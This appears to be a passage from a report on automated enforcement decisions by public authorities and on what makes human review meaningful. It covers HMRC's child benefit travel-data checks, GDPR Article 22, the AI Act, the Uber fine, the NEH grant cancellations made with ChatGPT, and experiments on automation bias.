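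A second check can remove many of the wrong flags. Suppose officials compare each flag with another source, which clears 80% of the wrongly flagged people but also 5% of those in breach. That leaves 8,550 correct flags and 3,960 wrong ones, so about 68% of the remaining flags are correct. The authority misses 450 real cases but avoids accusing 15,840 people who were not in breach.

The second source has to contain different information from the first. Looking up the woman's A$26,000 again would only have confirmed the Australian discrepancy, but a payslip or a call to her employer would have shown when she earned it.

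### Travel records and child benefit in the United Kingdom

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit. Parents must normally live in the UK to receive it, but after making a claim they may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. Some move abroad and keep receiving the money, often because they never report the move. To find them, HMRC began matching claimants against Home Office records of international travel. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what happened.

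HMRC tested the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed a few for reasons such as death or government service abroad. Experienced staff then checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and tax, for signs that the others were still working in the UK. This check removed 527 people, leaving 3,656. HMRC suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

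HMRC eventually classed 2,245 of the claimants it investigated as ineligible, about 1.1% of the original sample and close to the base rate in the example above. Another 1,938 had been wrongly flagged by the travel data. They were about 1% of the remaining claimants but 46% of the matches HMRC investigated.

HMRC considered the pilot a success. Of the families whose payments it suspended, 61% turned out to be ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and HMRC took this as support for suspending payments immediately. But it had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. Because the pilot was judged mainly by the money it saved, HMRC had little reason to worry about them.

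In August 2025 HMRC began using the method on a larger scale, and by the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It no longer checked PAYE records first. The government told Parliament that HMRC had left the check out "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). According to the National Audit Office, experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and thought the check too difficult for them. It planned instead to check the records at the end of each enquiry, after payments had stopped.

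A workshop of operational, policy and analytical staff made this decision in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC also had not noticed that the new data matches went back five years, while the pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months.

The travel records were unreliable evidence of where someone lived. They came mostly from information that airlines send before departure, so they could include passengers who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching used only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry could seem to have stayed abroad. So could someone from Northern Ireland who returned through Dublin and crossed the land border. Some records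 were wrong. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father whose payments stopped because HMRC had no record of his return from a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow. That trip would have been too old for the pilot's 12-month search.

By April 2026 HMRC had classed 9,010 of the 23,794 claimants as ineligible, or 38%. It had confirmed 8,829 as eligible and removed another 5,327 after finally checking their PAYE records. These 14,156 families, or 59%, had lost payments without HMRC establishing a breach. The other 628 cases were still open.

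Some of those 14,156 may have been ineligible. Once the problems became public, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof. The restored PAYE check was also less thorough than the original. The total is therefore a better guide to how many people HMRC could not show to be in breach than to how many were certainly entitled.

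HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October. It restored the 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November, apologised, and gave people another four weeks to reply. By the end of December it had settled 93% of the cases in which it found the family eligible. By April it had paid compensation to only 51 people, £3,200 in total, or about £63 each.

A PAYE check would not have prevented most of the harm, although its absence attracted most of the criticism. If HMRC had carried out the same simplified check before suspending anyone, 5,327 families would have kept their payments, but 8,829 eligible families would still have lost theirs. The more important change when HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 was to give families a month to reply before their payments can stop. HMRC also restored the initial PAYE check, added ferry and rail journeys to the data, and began with only 50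 new cases a week.

HMRC told the auditors that the 2025 suspensions were not automated, because a member of staff stopped each payment by hand. The decisions were therefore hybrid. Officials could have checked for a British job but had instructions to leave that until later, so they had little information with which to correct the software.

### Who has to prove what

An authority that wants to sanction somebody must in principle prove the breach, but all three schemes shifted much of this burden to the people they suspected. The authority pointed to a discrepancy, and the person had to explain it, often by proving that something had not happened.

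There is a reasonable case for asking people to help. A parent knows better than HMRC where she lives, and it may take her a few minutes to find a document that officials would need weeks to obtain. HMRC also argued that contacting only the people its data had flagged was less of a burden than asking every family to reconfirm its claim. That is a fair point, since nearly seven million families receive child benefit.

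But the person does not always have better evidence. Under Robodebt, Centrelink asked people about wages from as long as five years before the scheme began, and many would have thrown away their payslips or worked for a business that had since closed. The scheme required them to prove what they had earned, even though Centrelink could legally require an employer to produce records and a former employee could only ask for them.

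HMRC initially wanted up to four kinds of evidence, including travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a doctor's letter. A parent who had cancelled a holiday had no ticket for the journey home. HMRC believes most of the families had probably travelled to Europe and so received a 14-page form with 73 questions. It had not tested the longer form on claimants.

The outcome also depends on how an authority treats people who do not reply. A failure to reply could lead to a fraud finding under MiDAS or a debt under Robodebt, and HMRC ended the child benefit of people who did not respond. But a claimant may not reply because she has moved house, cannot read the letter or is too ill to open it. If HMRC counted everyone who failed to reply as ineligible, as its procedure suggests, some of the 9,010 may have been entitled to their money too. In that case, a low number of successful challenges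 is poor evidence that the original flags were right.

Stopping the payment first puts more pressure on people to answer. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document in which HMRC said that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". The loss of income then becomes a way of collecting evidence, and eligible families lose income too.

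Waiting would have cost HMRC little compared with the £60 million it estimates the 2025 enquiries saved. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, four more weeks of payments to all 9,010 families it classed as ineligible would have cost about £975,000, or somewhat more because some have several children. HMRC could have tried to recover that money later. Waiting would also have given 14,156 other families four weeks to explain themselves before losing any money.

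The calculation would be less favourable for a large one-off payment to somebody who might disappear with it. An authority could then have good reason to withhold the money briefly, but it would still have to investigate before calling the person a cheat. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that a weak suspicion can do much more damage when it leads to a demand to repay years of benefits at once.

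### Checking the evidence before using it

In China, Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, is meant to stop bad evidence at an earlier stage. It covers electronic monitoring equipment such as traffic cameras. Before using the equipment, an authority must review it legally and technically, make sure it meets the relevant standards, place it reasonably, mark it clearly and publish its location.

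The authority must then examine whether each record is true, clear, complete and accurate. It may not use a record as evidence for a penalty if the record has not been examined or fails the examination. It must also inform the person promptly and make it easy for her to look up the record and respond. The article does not expressly require a human to do the examining, so an authority might try to satisfy it with more software.

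A case in Foshan, in southern China, shows why rules on where cameras are placed matter as well as checks of each photograph. In spring 2021 Chinese media reported that a camera at a motorway fork had caught more than 600,000 drivers in about a year (an unaudited figure), many of them crossing a solid line after noticing too late which lane they needed. After the reports, the police changed the signs and road markings.

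An official examining one of the photographs would probably have seen a genuine offence, because the car had crossed the line. Only the number of offences in one place suggested that the road was confusing drivers. Article 41 was not yet in force, but it addresses this kind of problem by requiring equipment to be placed reasonably. To apply that requirement, someone has to look at all of a camera's results together and have the power to switch the camera off.

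Zhang wants automated systems to give the affected person a hearing in which she can help test the evidence. Before issuing a penalty, the software should send her the alleged facts, with the time and place, and a link to any photograph or video. She could then point out, for example, that the car in the picture is a different colour from hers. If she asked for an official, the system would have to transfer her, and the official would have to give reasons for rejecting any of her arguments. Zhang also warns that officials may trust the software so much that they assume it has already completed these steps.

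There is little evidence of how well such protections work in court. *China* (Wang Xixin, 2026), a short survey of Chinese law on automated administrative decisions, states that no citizen has yet sued the government over one. That seems to depend on a narrow definition, since the driver in Chengdu did complain in court about how a self-service machine had handled his penalty. Wang argues more broadly that the law grants these rights but authorities do not reliably respect them. In 2022 officials in Henan province turned people's COVID-19 health codes red to stop them from protesting about a banking fraud, and only a few low-ranking officials were demoted.

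Article 41 would also need adapting to deal with data matching. A rule that travel records must be complete would have helped British families, because gaps in the records caused many of the errors. It would not have stopped Robodebt, since the annual wage figure could be true, clear, complete and accurate without showing what a person earned in a particular fortnight. An equivalent rule for matched data would have to require checks on what the authority infers from a record as well as on the record itself.

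### Presuming that an unfavourable result is wrong

Administrative decisions normally take effect on the presumption that they are lawful, and the person affected has to challenge them. A Spanish proposal, *El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables* (Tahirí Moreno, 2023), would reverse this presumption when software produces a result that harms someone. The authority would have to assume that the software had failed, and the result would have no effect until an official had checked it, heard the person and given reasons based on facts and law.

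Favourable results would take effect at once. In Tahirí Moreno's example, software processes 1,000 applications for a subsidy, approving 900 and rejecting 100. The 900 successful applicants receive their decisions immediately, while an official reviews the 100 rejections and either corrects each result or confirms it with reasons. He calls this inverse proportionality and admits that extending the presumption to every result would bring back the old, fully human procedure.

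He developed the idea partly in response to BOSCO, a Spanish program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on electricity. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program always rejected widowed people on low incomes who met the conditions. BOSCO could not always find the information it needed, and electricity companies then told applicants that it was impossible to verify their income. A court later observed that in these cases the authority was supposed to ask for documents instead of refusing the discount. Under the presumption of fallibility, every refusal would have gone to an official, who could have noticed that a missing record was not evidence of a high income.

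The proposal would also have exposed the weakness of Robodebt. An official confirming a debt would have had to explain why they believed the woman had earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight. The software had only divided her annual income by 26, which is not a reason to believe it. In the British scheme, an official would have had to consider the family's explanation before stopping the payment, so merely stopping it by hand would not have been enough.

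Tahirí Moreno limits his proposal to bound decisions. He would allow supervised machine learning, which uses labelled examples, but for now would exclude unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels. He would also exclude fraud-detection algorithms for now because they are opaque and may discriminate. The distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is a doubtful place to draw the line. He describes supervised models as if a person had fixed every answer in advance, but they can be just as hard to explain as unsupervised ones. A better test would be whether the official can verify the particular result from evidence.

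The presumption would save little work in enforcement. It saves work in the subsidy example because 90% of the results are favourable, but almost every penalty or debt notice is unfavourable, so officials would have to review nearly all of them. Spending an hour on each of the 28,800 flags in the base-rate example would take about 18 full-time officials, each working 1,600 hours a year. That seems justified because around 19,800 of the flagged people have done nothing wrong. An hour for every camera fine would be much harder to justify, because most of the photographs officials checked would correctly show a speeding car.

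## What counts as a real human review

Sending every unfavourable result to an official, as Tahirí Moreno proposes, helps only if the official can reach a different result. The HMRC staff who suspended child benefit by hand in 2025 had too little information to do so, and were just approving a list.

An official decides a case, rather than just approving it, if what they find in the file could change the outcome. For example, software might flag a claimant for €3,000 in undeclared wages when the file includes a note of a telephone call in which the claimant reported the job. An official who is deciding the case will look for such a note and at least ask about it, while one who is just approving it sees only a name, a score and a "confirm" button. The log may show only an employee number and a time in both cases, so a signature is poor evidence of a review.

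### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities said in their 2017 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, so having a clerk click on every case is not enough. Someone who routinely applies a computer's results without influencing them does not count as a human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

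British law now contains a similar test. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, explains that a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

If a person's involvement counts as review, the decision is no longer classed as automated, and the legal safeguards for automated decisions do not apply. A token review can therefore leave a claimant worse off than no review. Unless someone challenges the classification, she loses those safeguards even though no person has judged her case.

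The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *Schufa* case, which Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes as its first on Article 22. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, the German credit agency. When she asked how Schufa had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline and treated the details as a trade secret. Schufa argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

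In December 2023 the Court disagreed, for three reasons. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about someone. Software alone had produced this probability. The score affected the woman significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every instance. The Court was also worried that treating the score as only preparation for a decision would leave a gap in protection. The woman could then get no proper explanation from Schufa, which would not have decided anything, or from the bank, which did not know how Schufa had reached the score.

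In enforcement, a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that officials rely too heavily on a score. Suppose a welfare agency receives fraud scores from a central data unit, and its officials stop payments to 97 out of every 100 people with a high score. The officials may follow the score blindly, or they may investigate each case properly and find that the score is usually right. An inspector would have to find out what they did in those 97 cases. The Court did not have to choose between such explanations, because it took the bank's heavy reliance on the score as given.

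### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act focuses more on the person who oversees the system than on the individual decision. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it for human oversight. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify ones for the user to put in place. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

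Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a welfare agency. The agency must assign oversight to competent people and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the agency must tell them it is being used. The agency must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is short for enforcement, because a dispute over a debt can easily last longer, and the logs showing how the software produced the debt may be deleted before the dispute ends.

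Annex III of the Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. An agency cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems just by having an official sign off on decisions. According to an article in the National Law Review, an AI system used in employment may count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. The same reasoning should apply to benefits.

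Other enforcement software falls outside these articles. The Act excludes tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category, and it does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written. The Act would probably not have covered a European version of Robodebt, because dividing a yearly income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR applies whatever technique the software uses.

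Article 14 also requires people to be able to oversee a system while it is in use, which is different from requiring them to judge each case. A supervisor who monitors error rates and can stop the system might satisfy much of it without reading any claimant's file. An authority could therefore comply with the AI Act and still make decisions that are solely automated under the GDPR.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, an agency that uses AI to reclaim benefits must comply with data protection law and national administrative law, but not with Articles 14 and 26. The National Law Review article advises organisations to prepare the documentation now.

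### What the British and Dutch regulators expect

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. *Automated decision making* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the draft's conditions for human review. A trained person with access to the relevant data and the power to alter the outcome must review every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep records of these reviews. Spot checks are not enough. A council that checks 200 of 10,000 penalty notices may learn that its software is accurate, but nobody has reviewed the other 9,800.

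The ICO had reason to make its draft guidance specific. Its accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the ICO's finding that, in recruitment, tools employers described as "decision-support" often made the decision in practice.

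The draft is more lenient about what counts as a decision. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, software makes a decision only if it assesses something about the person, so "just applying a rule that a human has already set" does not count. Inside Privacy gives the example of a system that accepts or declines payment cards by type. On this view, software that looks up the standard fine for a speed may not be making a decision, in which case the driver would not get the safeguards for automated decisions. The European authorities took the opposite view of camera fines in 2017.

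The British approach makes some sense for a fixed fine, which leaves a reviewer little to judge, but it becomes risky when the rule is wrong. Robodebt's software also applied a rule that people had set. Its averaging arguably counts as analysis because it involves inferring what someone earned each fortnight, but an authority that wanted to avoid the safeguards would surely argue otherwise. The ICO could still settle the point, since the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expects final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

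The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced its own guidance on human intervention in July 2025, in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance is a practical aid for organisations designing a review process. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government page, the guidance is meant to help people make decisions thoughtfully and to prevent unintentional exclusion or discrimination.

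Organisations that commented on the Dutch draft asked for more legal detail, including what a "decision" is, when one affects a person significantly, and what legal status the guidance would have, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the summary of their responses. Some also asked about human intervention after a fully automated decision. That is a separate matter, because a person who reconsiders a fine at the driver's request provides a remedy but does not make the original fine a human decision.

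The AP's most useful statement on enforcement is its October 2024 advice to the Dutch government, which accepts that authorities may use software to select cases for scrutiny without a specific statute, provided a person then meaningfully assesses each case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Authorities must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The AP repeated these conditions to the tax administration in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter explaining why it wanted a plan.

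Both regulators therefore want the human assessment to come before the consequences. HMRC's child benefit scheme, which stopped payments first, would probably not have met either standard.

### What a reviewer needs

No single legal text lists everything a reviewer needs, but together these sources support five working conditions.

A real review first requires access to the underlying evidence. The 2017 guidelines require the reviewer to consider all relevant data, so a score or a one-line summary is not enough. For the claimant with €3,000 in apparently undeclared wages, the reviewer needs the employer's payroll entries, the claimant's declarations and the notes of her calls. An inspector could pick some closed cases, check whether the evidence is available on a reviewer's screen, and use the log to see whether the reviewer opened it.

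Sometimes nobody can obtain the evidence behind an output. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) argues that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the results. If checking is impracticable, the model may be unsuitable for the task. The same seems true of a fraud score that officials cannot trace to facts in the file or test against other evidence.

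Both the 2017 guidelines and Article 26 require reviewers to be competent. A competent reviewer must know the rules she is applying, including what would excuse the claimant, and how the software tends to go wrong. An official who understands child benefit perfectly may still not know that flight records can include passengers who never boarded. Training certificates are weak evidence of this knowledge. A better test would be to give reviewers a few old cases in which the software made a plausible mistake and see who notices.

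None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. But a reviewer who must consider all the relevant data needs time to read it, and the support that Article 26 requires should include enough staff. A reviewer who has to close 120 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has less than four minutes for each. That may be plenty of time to check a photograph of a parked car, but not to read a 14-page form and three months of bank statements. An inspector could compare how long each file was open with how much there was to read, and look for bulk approvals like those Revenue NSW introduced for its garnishee orders.

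Reviewers must be able to depart from the output in the software, as well as being allowed to by the rules. The traffic police in Zhuhai could legally choose a lower fine, but their platform accepted only the maximum. The simplest way for an inspector to check is to enter a test case and try to reject the flag or change the amount. The inspector should then check that the correction reaches any connected databases, since the police who cleared Wang Li's name could not remove the error from other systems.

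Finally, the reviewer must not be penalised for disagreeing with the software. The laws do not expressly require this, but it follows from the requirement of authority, because an official will not use a power if using it hurts her appraisal. The penalty can be as small as extra work. If confirming a flag takes one click but rejecting it takes a written explanation and a manager's approval, a tired official has a reason to confirm. An inspector could count the steps needed to confirm and to reject a flag, read the performance targets, and ask what happened to the reviewers who rejected the most flags.

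Managers still need to supervise reviewers, since a reviewer might drop well-founded cases out of laziness or to help a friend. They can ask her for a short reason whichever way she decides, and judge her on those reasons rather than on how often she agrees with the software.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the AP fined the taxi platform Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association representing more than 170 drivers, complained to the French regulator, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Uber is a private company, but Article 22 also binds public authorities.

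Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, such as those who seemed to have taken detours to inflate the fare. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The AP found no human intervention at all and held that the decisions affected drivers significantly, because they could not earn money while blocked. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports that the AP also found that Uber had not properly told drivers about the automated decisions.

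Uber disputes part of this. In the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. According to the same report, 126 drivers were deactivated over ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

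If the AP's findings are right, nobody had looked at the drivers' accounts at all, so the case was an easy one under Article 22 and gives little guidance on how thorough a review must be. It gives more guidance on when the review must happen. Uber argued that people examined the fraud cases before making a suspension permanent, but the AP treated the temporary suspension as a significant decision in itself. If the courts agree, a welfare agency that automatically freezes a payment and investigates afterwards could hardly argue that the freeze was only a preliminary step.

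The size of Uber's fine is a poor guide to what a public authority might face. Mills & Reeve put it at almost 2% of its worldwide turnover, about half the maximum for a company. An authority that is not running a business has no such turnover, so its maximum is €20 million. The GDPR also lets each member state decide whether to fine public authorities at all.

### The cancelled humanities grants

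In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, museums and other cultural work. A federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful in May 2026. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs how officials chose the grants.

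The president had ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The agency's own staff rated its grants by how closely they related to these subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the cost-cutting unit DOGE, then took over. Neither had experience in government, grant administration or judging humanities projects.

Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked whether the grant related "at all" to DEI. He wanted a yes or no with an explanation in fewer than 120 characters total. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret it. He copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. Neither man read the grant applications.

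ChatGPT's results were erratic. It marked a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI, but not a programme of war literature for veterans in West Texas. The government cancelled 1,057 grants that this process had identified as related to DEI, and could not point to any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant.

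The law gave these decisions to the agency's head, then acting chairman Michael McDonald. He did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. When he saw the list, he asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox had already told him that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was untrue and just a tactic to hurry him. DOGE sent the letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom, a signature the judge called a "fig leaf".

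The grantees lost their money, and the letters also told them that their grants materially failed to comply with the terms, although nobody had examined whether that was true of any of them.

Almost every condition for a real review was missing, so grantees did not get the judgement that the law required. Fox and Cavanaugh, who chose the grants, had the power in practice to keep one, but they lacked the expertise and didn't look at the evidence. McDonald, whose name appeared on the letters, knew the field and held the legal authority, but he could not get his objections acted on.

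McMahon rejected the government's argument that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". An official who signs whatever the software produces is therefore still responsible for it, at least when the output is discriminatory.

McMahon based the ruling on freedom of speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal power over the grants, and it does not establish a right to human review. A careful reading of every application would not have cured these defects, because the criterion was unlawful. Fox even testified that he agreed with some of the classifications, including one that marked a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust as DEI. A reviewer with all the evidence, time and authority she needs may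 still reach an unlawful decision if she applies an unlawful test.

The case also shows how much an outside check depends on records. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more, including material on the use of ChatGPT and how DOGE had selected the grants. A grantee who had received only the letter would have seen McDonald's name but could not have known that he had objected.

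## How often reviewers correct the machine

A welfare agency could meet every legal condition for a real review and still not know how many wrong flags its reviewers catch. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found that policymakers had rarely looked for evidence on this. He compared the requirements in 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms with research on how people use software advice, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

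### Green's 41 policies

The survey reflects the position in 2021–22, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Twenty-three of the documents were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial uses of risk scores in the United States. Criminal courts use such scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

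Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that these restrictions did not apply to most of the decisions people were worried about, because officials already took part in them. Fourteen documents, including all ten on the American scores, emphasise that officials keep their discretion and may override the software. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, which in practice means reviewers can disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

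Green found little evidence that human oversight of automated decisions works. In London, police officers judged three times as many live facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the software would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations did not help much, and in some experiments they made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted after researchers trained people and told them to verify the output.

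He also argues that these policies do harm by letting an agency adopt poor software and blame the reviewer when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen the system, which the chief had said was wrong 96% of the time.

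Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which are unusually hard to review. A judge cannot check whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, but a benefits official can often find out whether a claimant reported her job. Reviewers in enforcement may therefore do better than judges if they have the records.

Green mentions one study that supports this. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where the software had displayed some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account. The paper also cites earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on software, while having to answer to others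 reduced it.

### Testing reviewers before using the software

Green would keep people in the process. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it should justify doing so in a written report.

The agency must first show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses would be forbidden, however accurate the software. For the rest, how much software should do depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software can do most of the work when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, but people should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. Where these considerations conflict, people should decide unless tests show that the software improves their decisions.

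The report must then show that people can oversee this particular algorithm. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who will use the software. After launch, the agency would track overrides and check them for racial disparities.

Finally, the agency would have to publish the report and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the algorithm. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

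Under this procedure, HMRC could not have assumed in 2025 that checking wage records was too difficult for its temporary staff. It would have had to give them old travel matches and see how many mistakes they found. If they found few, HMRC would have had to wait for experienced staff or improve the matching. The public vote seems less important than the test. A council can approve a bad system, and its elected members may be as reassured to hear that "an official reviews every case" as the legislators in Green's survey were.

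None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test before use. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, researchers later urged the EU to require one. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. This is a problem for an agency that expects new reviewers to learn the software's weaknesses on the job.

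### When people follow software advice

Later experiments suggest that automation bias is less general than Green's survey implies. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

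The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert, so replacing the software with one would not have prevented it.

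The third experiment had the most relevant participants, 1,345 civil servants. They showed no automation bias and, this time, no selective adherence. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently exposed discrimination in a system that relied on an algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to that danger. If so, the effect may fade, and officials in a country without such a scandal might behave more like the participants in the second experiment.

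Selective adherence matters a great deal for enforcement because it can go unnoticed when the average correction rate looks reasonable. Suppose software wrongly flags 5,000 people from a minority and 5,000 others. If reviewers clear 20% of the wrong flags in the minority and 40% in the other group, they clear 30% overall. But 4,000 innocent people from the minority still face a penalty, compared with 3,000 from the other group.

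The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 other people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep money. The researchers then trained software on these results to predict who would be a good worker or a reliable borrower.

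One version of the software ignored gender and nationality. The other, which the researchers called "generic", used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one version or with no advice. The researchers told those using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose performed well.

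The professionals followed the two versions equally often, but even when the software's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without advice, they slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared among those using the fair version and turned into discrimination against women among those using the generic one. The fair version did not reduce bias based on nationality.

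Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. But the software still changed the outcome for women. An auditor who saw how often people disagreed with the software might have concluded that they were judging independently, even though its bias was still affecting their choices.

The payment may have encouraged some of the discrimination, because the generic version was more accurate and following it would have earned most participants more. This makes the experiment more like real work. In interviews, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the software. A benefits investigator with a savings target might similarly put her agency's interests first.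 In a summary for policymakers, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite a Dutch study which found that police officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. This is sensible if an officer's judgement is good, but it means the software is least likely to change her mind when she is wrong. It also makes the officer and the software a poor check on each other when both make the same mistake.

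An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (April 2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Here too, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

An agency cannot use these percentages directly to estimate how many wrong flags its staff would miss. They seem to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. If the advice had been wrong in one trial out of five, for example, people who followed wrong advice in 9% of all trials would have missed 45% of the errors. The cadets, who were training to be army officers, may also have behaved differently from a benefits official with a long queue of files.

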